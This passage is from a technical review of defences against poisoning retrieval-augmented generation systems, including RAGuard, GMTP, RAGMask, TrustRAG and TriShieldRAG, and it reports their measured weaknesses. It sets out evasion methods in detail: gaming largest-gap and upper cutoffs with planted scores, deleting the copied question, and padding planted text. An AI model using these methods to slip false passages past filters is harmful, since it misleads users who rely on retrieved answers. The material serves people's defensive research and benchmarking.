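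### Planted scores and adaptive cutoffs

Very high scores can also distort cutoffs that are set separately for each query. Taguchi and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their method, which keeps the chunks above the largest gap between ranked scores. An example with invented scores shows how the rules themselves would produce this effect.

Suppose three relevant chunks score 0.71, 0.68 and 0.66, and weaker ones score 0.49, 0.47, 0.46, 0.44, 0.43 and so on in small steps. A rule that cuts at the largest gap keeps the three relevant chunks, because the largest gap is the 0.17 between 0.66 and 0.49. An attacker then plants two chunks that score 0.97 and 0.96. The largest gap is now 0.25, between 0.96 and 0.71, so the rule keeps the two planted chunks and discards all the clean ones. This happens whenever the gap between the lowest planted score and the best clean score is larger than every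 other gap the rule considers.

| Rule | Kept before the attack | Kept after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff of 0.6 | 3 clean | 2 planted, 3 clean |
| At least 80% of the top score | 3 clean | 2 planted |
| Largest gap, no buffer | 3 clean | 2 planted |
| Largest gap, buffer of five | 8 clean | 2 planted, 5 clean |

The fixed cutoff keeps all three relevant chunks because the planted scores don't affect it. The rule based on the top score fails because its limit rises from 0.57 to 0.78.

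Coinbase's clustering rule is a little harder to exploit because it favours later cuts. With ten candidates and new clusters at ranks 3 and 6, the early cut scores 1 + 0.3 = 1.30 and the later one scores 0.17/0.25 + 0.6 = 1.28. The early cut is narrowly chosen, so only the planted chunks remain. With 40 candidates, the advantage of a later cut shrinks, and the scores are about 1.08 and 0.83.

The buffer in Taguchi and colleagues' method reduces the attack's effect, because the five chunks it adds here include all three relevant ones. But a question that needs eight clean chunks would lose three of them. An attacker could also fill the buffer by planting one chunk with a similarity of 0.97 and five at 0.72. The largest gap would then be just below the first chunk, the buffer would add the other five planted chunks, and the model would receive no clean text.

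## Rejecting matches that are too close, and adding other signals

If planted text tends to score higher than clean text, a filter could reject passages that match the query too well. This works best against attackers who copy the target question into the document. Attackers can often evade the filter by leaving the question out, and the filter can also discard good evidence. Other filters check why a passage scores high, how similar the retrieved passages are to each other, or where they came from. These catch some attacks that a similarity score misses, but a well-written falsehood can still get past them.

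### A ceiling on the score

An upper cutoff υ (upsilon) removes every chunk that scores above it. Combined with a lower cutoff τ, it leaves a band of acceptable scores. The learned band that Shim and colleagues developed also drops the closest matches, but it does so to improve accuracy, not to stop attackers. With both cutoffs in place, a planted chunk p reaches the prompt when

max(τ, c_k) ≤ s(q, p) ≤ υ

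where c_k is the score of the k-th best clean chunk that the upper cutoff hasn't removed.

In the earlier moon example, the forged encyclopaedia entry scored 0.86 and the best clean chunk 0.81. An upper cutoff (υ) of 0.85 removes the forgery and keeps the clean chunk, which no minimum score could do. But an attacker who rewords the forgery until it scores 0.84 gets it past the filter, and it still ranks first. An attacker with a copy of the encoder can do this by stopping the optimisation before the score reaches the cutoff. Lowering υ to 0.80 would remove both the reworded forgery and the best clean chunk.

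A single upper cutoff also has to work for both easy and hard queries. In the example of the two questions about the landing, the correct chunk scored 0.88 for the precise question and 0.58 for the vague one. An upper cutoff of 0.85 would discard the correct chunk for the precise question but keep a forged chunk that scored 0.80 for the vague one.

The case for an upper cutoff rests on a gap in similarity scores. Measurements by Xian and colleagues suggest that clean results score, on average, well below a document that starts with a copy of the question. This leaves room for a cutoff in between, as long as attackers keep copying the question.

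### How RAGuard works

RAGuard, the defence in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, combines an upper cutoff with tests of how natural a text looks to a language model. For each query, it:

1. retrieves N texts instead of k, by default three times as many, so that clean texts make up a larger share;
2. splits each text into two halves and calculates how predictable each half is;
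3. calculates the similarity between each text and the query;
4. removes a text if any of its tests finds an extreme value;
5. passes the best k of the remaining texts to the language model, or all of them if there are fewer than k.

If filtering removes every result, RAGuard retrieves a larger set, such as the top 2N, and tries again. It therefore can't use an empty result to signal that the collection holds no answer. The larger set also includes weaker matches from further down the list.

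To measure predictability, RAGuard uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. For a text R with words r₁, r₂ and so on, the score is

f(R) = −(1/|R|) Σ log p(rᵢ | the words before rᵢ)

where |R| is the number of words. A high value means that GPT-2 found the words hard to predict. (This is the logarithm of the usual perplexity.) RAGuard then calculates two numbers from the halves:

difference = f(first half) − f(second half)

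maximum = the larger of f(first half) and f(second half)

The difference between the two halves of a text can reveal a fluent lie attached to a string of optimised gibberish. The maximum catches texts in which both halves are odd, because the difference between them could be small.

RAGuard sets its limits using a random sample of 1,000 texts from the database. It removes a text if its difference is in the lowest or highest 2.5% of the sample's values, or if its maximum is in the highest 2.5%. The similarity test is one-tailed, so it removes only texts with unusually high scores. Together, the tests could flag up to 10% of clean texts even without an attack.

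The description of the similarity test can't be quite right as written. It compares retrieved texts with random ones, but retrieved texts are by definition among the closest to the query in the database. In a collection of 2.7 million texts, about 67,000 should score above the 97.5th percentile of a random sample. The top 15 would all be among them, so the test would remove every retrieved text. That didn't happen in the reported results, so the developers presumably used a different reference group.

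They tested RAGuard against PoisonedRAG, an attack by Zou and colleagues (2025) that plants five false passages for each target question. The table gives the share of planted passages that each version missed.

| Dataset | Similarity test alone | Perplexity tests alone | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 30.5% | 10.7% | 3.8% |
| MS MARCO | 79.8% | 35.0% | 7.6% |
| HotpotQA | 50.2% | 29.5% | 5.9% |

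The upper cutoff is the weakest part of RAGuard on all three datasets. With the similarity test alone, the system answered 28.7% of the MS MARCO questions correctly, compared with 97.3% when it used all the tests.

The reported losses of clean text are inconsistent. On Natural Questions, the similarity test alone removed 4.7% of clean texts, the similarity and difference tests together removed 40.0%, and the full set of tests removed 2.8%. Any one positive test removes a text, so adding a test can't reduce the losses if the texts and limits stay the same.

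RAGuard also comes with a mathematical guarantee, but the proof uses the share of poisoned texts in the whole database, which does not account for how attacks concentrate those texts around a question. With 500 poisoned texts among 2.7 million, that share is about 0.02%. If all five poisoned texts for a question are among the 15 that RAGuard retrieves, they make up 33% of the retrieved texts.

The developers also tested RAGuard against two attacks designed to evade it. In one, GPT-4 paraphrased the planted texts, and in the other, people rewrote them by hand. RAGuard missed at most 7.7% of the GPT-4 paraphrases and 2.3% of the manual rewrites. The rewording was meant to make the texts look natural, not to lower their similarity to the question, so these attacks hardly tested the upper cutoff.

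### Good evidence is close to the query too

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, object that planted and relevant documents both lie close to the query. A filter that uses only the vectors may therefore miss planted documents and discard relevant ones.

Legitimate pages of frequently asked questions print a question and then its answer, just as a poisoned document with a question prefix does. If a company's help page has the heading "How do I reset my password?" and a customer types the same words, the chunk should score very high, so an upper cutoff could remove it.

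Losing a small percentage of clean results can affect a much larger percentage of queries. Suppose a developer sets the cutoff to remove the highest-scoring 2.5% of clean search results, and the system retrieves five chunks per query. Over 100 queries, the filter removes about 12 of the 500 clean results. If each was the best match for a different query, about 12% of the queries lose their best evidence.

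### Deleting the copied question

In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) tested how much filters such as RAGuard depend on the copied question. PoisonedRAG's released code puts the target question at the start of every planted passage, although the archive of example passages contains only the text that follows. Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question and changed nothing else.

The experiment used 24,295 documents from Natural Questions and ten search results per question. Of the passages that omitted their target question, 93% still appeared in the search results for it. RAGuard's miss rate rose from 19.1% to 76.3%, while its false-positive rate hardly changed. The table compares RAGuard with other filters on the same passages.

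| Filter | Missed with the question | Missed without it | Clean passages removed, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5%, 6.1% |
| Simple check for the copied question | 0.0% | 88.2% | 2.5%, 2.3% |
| GPT-2 perplexity alone | 100% | 100% | 0.5%, 0.5% |
| Kumar and Sahaym's learned filter | 1.5% | 11.8% | 1.0%, 1.4% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0.0% | 7.0% | 14.9%, 15.3% |
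| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% | 2.5%, 11.7% |

A simple check for the question's words caught every planted passage in the original attack. A filter can therefore do very well on this benchmark even if it cannot recognise false or malicious text. TrustRAG and RAGDefender look for passages that resemble each other, which explains why their performance fell less when the question was removed from the planted passages.

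The test does not isolate the effect of RAGuard's upper cutoff. The copied question raises the similarity score, but it also makes the first half of the passage differ from the second, which could trigger the perplexity tests.

Many published results may have the same weakness. Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 evaluations of RAG defences and confirmed that eight used planted text containing the target question. Five used text with another giveaway, such as an unusual length or the same fragment repeated up to ten times. Two used neither. For the other six, including RAGuard's, the published material didn't show how the attack text was built. Twelve of the 21 evaluations gave no false-positive rate for their cutoff.

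Leaving out the question reduces the number of planted passages that are retrieved. With the Contriever encoder and PoisonedRAG's own search results, an average of 4.79 of the five planted passages reached the top five with the question and 2.40 without it, which is still almost half of a five-chunk prompt.

### A good ranking and a bad cutoff

A filter gives each passage a suspicion score and removes those that score above a limit. Researchers often summarise such a filter by its AUROC, the probability that a random planted passage gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC does not measure whether the limit is in the right place.

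Suppose a filter removes passages with a suspicion score above 0.5:

| | Clean passages | Planted passages | AUROC | Planted passages missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 | 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Altered attack | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 | 1 | 3 of 3 |

The filter still ranks every planted passage above every clean one, but it now misses all the planted ones. Moving the limit to 0.25 would restore perfect detection.

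Kumar and Sahaym found a real case of this with medical texts. Their planted passages were much shorter than the clean ones, so they padded them to normal length with words in random order, which left the false claims unchanged. They then compared the filter's miss rate at its normal limit with its miss rate at a limit chosen to remove 5% of clean passages.

| Change | Filter | AUROC | Missed at the normal limit | Missed at the 5% limit |
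|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding (medical texts) | learned filter | 1.000 → 0.953 | 0% → 98.6% | 0% → 32.1% |
| Question deleted (Natural Questions) | RAGuard | 0.953 → 0.758 | 19.1% → 76.3% | 21.6% → 79.6% |

The learned filter missed almost every padded passage at its normal limit, despite a high AUROC of 0.953. A better limit would have caught about two thirds of them. An operator can find such a limit without examples of the new attack, because it depends only on the scores of clean passages.

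Setting a new limit doesn't fix RAGuard, because deleting the question damaged the ranking itself. With a limit that allowed it to remove 5% of the clean passages, RAGuard still missed about 80% of the planted ones.

The learned filter failed because it treated short documents as suspicious and longer ones as safe. In a separate comparison, removing document length from its inputs cut the miss rate on the padded passages from 98.8% to 2.6%. Another kind of model, trained on the same inputs, missed none. The failure was therefore a weakness of this filter, not necessarily of all learned filters.

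When the researchers both deleted the question and padded the medical passages, the learned filter's AUROC fell to about 0.5 and no limit could help. But only 18% of those passages still reached the search results. An attacker who disguises a document may also make it harder to retrieve, so a test of evasion needs to measure both detection and retrieval.

The study has important limits. It is an October 2026 preprint that used only 40 evaluation questions per collection and one small encoder, a MiniLM model. The four collections had between 21,000 and 34,000 documents, whereas many retrieval benchmarks have millions, and the researchers expect fewer passages to survive without the question in a collection that large. They found no public code for RAGuard, so they wrote their own version, which missed 19.1% of the original passages on Natural Questions, compared with the 3.8% that RAGuard's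 developers reported. The change from 19.1% to 76.3% is more informative than either figure alone because only the question changed.

### The same weakness in a layered defence

Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, found a similar weakness in their own defence, using a different encoder and a much larger collection of all 2.68 million Natural Questions passages. The first of their system's three filters checks each document for suspicious features, the second ranks the documents by trust, and the third compares the answers of three language models.

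The first filter doesn't use the query's similarity score. It mainly adds penalties for three text patterns:

- 0.5 if the document contains the exact target question;
- 0.4 if it is short and contains a question-like sentence;
- 0.3 if it uses stock phrases such as "verified records".

It blocks a document whose suspicion score reaches 0.5, and the copied question alone is enough to reach that. Repetition and distance from the rest of the collection can also raise the score.

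Mohanty and colleagues then left out the question and gave each planted passage a plausible title. The first filter's score fell from 0.5 to zero, and all 500 passages they tested got through. The other two filters didn't make up for the loss.

| Attack on Natural Questions | Wrong answers without a defence | Wrong answers with all three filters |
|---|---|---|
| With the copied question | 79% | 1% |
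| Without it, with a plausible title | 56% | 62% |

The lower figure for the undefended system suggests that the copied question strengthens the attack. But an attacker facing this defence gains far more by leaving the question out. On HotpotQA, the altered attack succeeded 86% of the time without the defence and 85% with it.

This supports Kumar and Sahaym's warning about benchmarks, though the first filter tests for text patterns, not high similarity. The altered attack required only knowledge of what the filter looks for, not optimisation or access to the encoder.

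### Masking parts of a document

A more selective approach is to ask which words make a document score high. RAGMask, a defence by Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, assumes that a few words account for most of a planted document's score. For each query, it:

1. retrieves more documents than it needs;
2. divides each document into short segments;
3. masks one segment at a time and scores the document again;
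4. removes the segment if the score fell by at least a set amount, δ (delta);
5. rescores what remains of each document and keeps the best matches.

Suppose δ is 0.2. A planted chunk consists of the copied question "When did we go to the moon?" and a passage about Dutch clothing, and scores 0.86. With the question masked, it scores only 0.30, so RAGMask removes the question and ranks the chunk by its new score. A clean chunk about the landing might fall only from 0.81 to 0.74 when RAGMask masks its most relevant sentence, because the other sentences are relevant too.

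However, a clean chunk's score can also depend on a single sentence. If a long page about the history of NASA mentions the landing only once, masking that sentence could lower the page's score from 0.60 to 0.35. RAGMask would then treat that sentence like a copied question and rank the page lower. A larger δ protects such pages but also lets more planted text keep its score.

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested RAGMask with four encoders on Natural Questions and a collection of financial questions. It reduced the success of all four attacks they tried, including one that copied the query into the document. The attacks made otherwise irrelevant documents retrievable, which is the situation RAGMask should handle best.

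A perplexity filter did much worse against readable attacks. On Natural Questions, the average perplexity was 143 for clean documents, 119 for documents containing the copied query, and 74 for text from a language model trained to write retrievable documents. The planted text looked more natural than the clean text, so a filter that rejects high perplexity would remove the clean documents first.

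RAGMask takes a lot of computation because the encoder has to process each masked version. A chunk of 800 tokens has 40 segments of 20 tokens, so checking 20 such chunks takes 800 encoder runs per query. The system can run them in parallel, and encoders are usually much smaller than the language model that writes the answer.

RAGPart, the companion method, does most of its computation in advance. It cuts each document into fragments and encodes them separately. It then averages the vectors of different combinations of fragments, runs the search with each set of averages, and keeps the documents that appear most often across the results.

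Averaging a copied query with other fragments weakens its match to the query. Suppose one of a document's five fragments is an exact copy of the query, and the other four have a cosine of 0.1 with the query and 0.5 with each other. Averaging the copy with two of the other fragments lowers its cosine with the query from 1 to about 0.57. Four of the ten possible combinations of three fragments don't contain the copy, and their averages have a cosine of only about 0.12 with the query. RAGPart reduced attacks slightly more than RAGMask but also retrieved slightly fewer useful documents.

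Neither method can identify a false statement that naturally matches the query. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of "The capital of France is Berlin" as a result for "what is the capital of France?", where every part of the false sentence is relevant. The same applies to a forged entry that dates the first moon landing to 1971, since masking would affect its score much as it would a true entry's.

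### Checking the words that raise the score

GMTP, the defence proposed by Kim and colleagues, also looks for the words behind a high score, but then asks whether they fit the surrounding text. It first calculates how strongly each token affects the similarity score:

g_t = ‖∇ₑ s(q, c)‖

Here e is the encoder's vector for token t, and g_t measures how fast the score changes when that vector changes. GMTP hides up to ten of the most influential tokens, one at a time. BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, then estimates the probability of each hidden token from the text around it.

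The document's score is the average of the five lowest probabilities. A low score suggests that someone inserted words to attract the search engine. GMTP removes the document if its score is below one tenth of the average score for 1,000 relevant documents from the same dataset.

In tests with one retriever (DPR), three attacks and three datasets, GMTP removed at least 99.9% of the planted documents. The average probability of the tested tokens was at most 0.06% in planted documents and between 14% and 34% in relevant ones. GMTP also caught the readable optimised text from Adversarial Decoding, whereas a perplexity filter caught only 21% to 62% of it.

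GMTP also removes useful documents, because relevant text can contain rare names and technical terms that are hard to guess. In tests with two of the attacks, filtering a clean collection lowered nDCG@10 (a measure of ranking quality between 0 and 1) from 0.418 to 0.389 on Natural Questions and from 0.171 to 0.114 on MS MARCO. In tests with PoisonedRAG, the filtered scores were 0.478 and 0.132, respectively. A clean collection contains no planted text, so the choice of attack shouldn't affect these scores unless the filter's settings also changed.

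Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GMTP may not detect naturally written falsehoods, which they did not test. They point out that an attacker who doesn't optimise a text can't be sure that the system will retrieve it. But in the tests without a copied question, systems often retrieved ordinary false passages. In the small collection used by Kumar and Sahaym, 93% of these passages reached the top ten. In the large collection used by Mohanty and colleagues, such passages led to wrong answers to 56% of questions.

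### Similarity between the retrieved passages

Another approach compares the retrieved passages with each other. If an attacker plants five passages with the same false answer, they may resemble each other more than five independent documents would. TrustRAG's first stage groups the passages and removes suspiciously similar ones, using fixed limits. RAGDefender instead estimates for each query how many passages the attacker planted and removes that many, choosing the ones most similar to each other.

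Kumar and Sahaym tested both filters on four collections, with the copied question left in the planted passages. The table shows how many planted passages each filter missed and how many clean ones it removed.

| Collection | TrustRAG: planted missed | TrustRAG: clean removed | RAGDefender: planted missed | RAGDefender: clean removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.0% | 14.9% | 4.5% | 2.5% |
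| Medical | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 5.5% |
| Financial | 0.9% | 66.5% | 8.1% | 11.9% |
| Legal | 0.4% | 14.7% | 33.9% | 2.9% |

The fixed limits caught almost all the planted passages but removed from 1.4% to 66.5% of the clean ones. Financial reports often repeat the same wording from year to year, which may explain why TrustRAG removed so many. RAGDefender removed clean text at more even rates, but it missed a third of the planted passages in the legal collection.

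The measured loss of clean texts also depends on the test. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* reports that TrustRAG removed 55.2% of clean texts on Natural Questions, while Kumar and Sahaym measured 12.2% with TrustRAG's own code.

A filter that misses little planted text may still leave the user without evidence. With the original PoisonedRAG passages and five results per query, TrustRAG's code removed 99% of the planted text but left the prompt empty for 84 of 100 questions, because the planted passages had already pushed the clean ones out of the results. An empty prompt prevents a planted answer, but the attacker has still stopped the system from using its documents.

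An attacker who plants only one passage leaves no group of copies to find. Planted passages for different questions won't resemble each other either, unless the attacker reuses the same text.

TriShieldRAG's second filter uses the opposite rule and gives a document more trust if it shares many words with the other results. This helps while clean documents dominate. But the planted passages repeat the same false claim, so they can appear more consistent than the clean ones. Mohanty and colleagues expected this to happen when more than half of the results were planted. It happened at 21% on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA, and 56% on MS MARCO.

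The attack succeeded against the full defence for 13% of questions when one of the five results was planted and 42% when two were. The final vote among three language models was not an independent check, because all three read the same documents. When almost all the results were planted text, the models agreed with each other 96% of the time, and nearly all their answers were wrong.

### Relevance and trust

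A similarity score measures whether a document matches the query and not whether its source is reliable. Systems can add information about the source, known as provenance. TriShieldRAG combines it with similarity in a single score:

trust = 0.45 × source + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

Each part runs from 0 to 1, and the system drops documents with a total below 0.35. A curated source gets 1.0, an unknown source 0.5 and a source marked as poisoned 0.1. Relevance has the smallest weight because the attacker controls it most directly.

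When these numbers are added, a strong value for one can hide a weak value for another. The table applies the formula to four invented documents.

| Document | Source | Consistency | Relevance | Trust | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated but irrelevant | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.45 | kept |
| Useful, unknown source | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.47 | kept |
| False, correctly marked as poisoned | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.51 | kept |
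| Useful, wrongly marked as poisoned | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.29 | dropped |

The false document ranks first even though the system has marked its source as poisoned, because its high consistency and relevance outweigh the penalty. The same penalty removes a useful document whose source is mislabelled. A heavier penalty would exclude more false documents from marked sources, but it would also exclude more of the useful documents from mislabelled sources.

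Mohanty and colleagues saw the first problem in their tests, where every planted document carried the label "POISONED". When four of five results were planted, a planted document still ranked first for 12% of questions on MS MARCO, 32% on Natural Questions and 63% on HotpotQA. They consider it unrealistic to assume such reliable labels, since the purpose of the defence is to identify planted documents. The source labels in Kumar and Sahaym's experiment also revealed exactly which passages were planted, so they did not count a result as evidence of detection if it used those labels.

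A system can avoid the trade-off inside the formula by applying the two conditions separately. It could first restrict the search to approved sources and then rank those documents by similarity. A close match to the query could then no longer offset a marked document's source, and planted text from outside the approved sources could not displace clean results. However, the system would also lose useful documents from unapproved sources.

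Approving a source doesn't guarantee its text either, because insiders can alter it. Mohanty and colleagues cite tests of RAGShield, a system designed to catch insider changes to figures in official documents, such as a tax deduction changed from $15,000 to $15,500. The cosine similarity between the original and altered versions was above 0.999, so an upper or lower cutoff would almost always treat them alike. RAGShield instead extracts the figures and compares them with a registry drawn from several sources.
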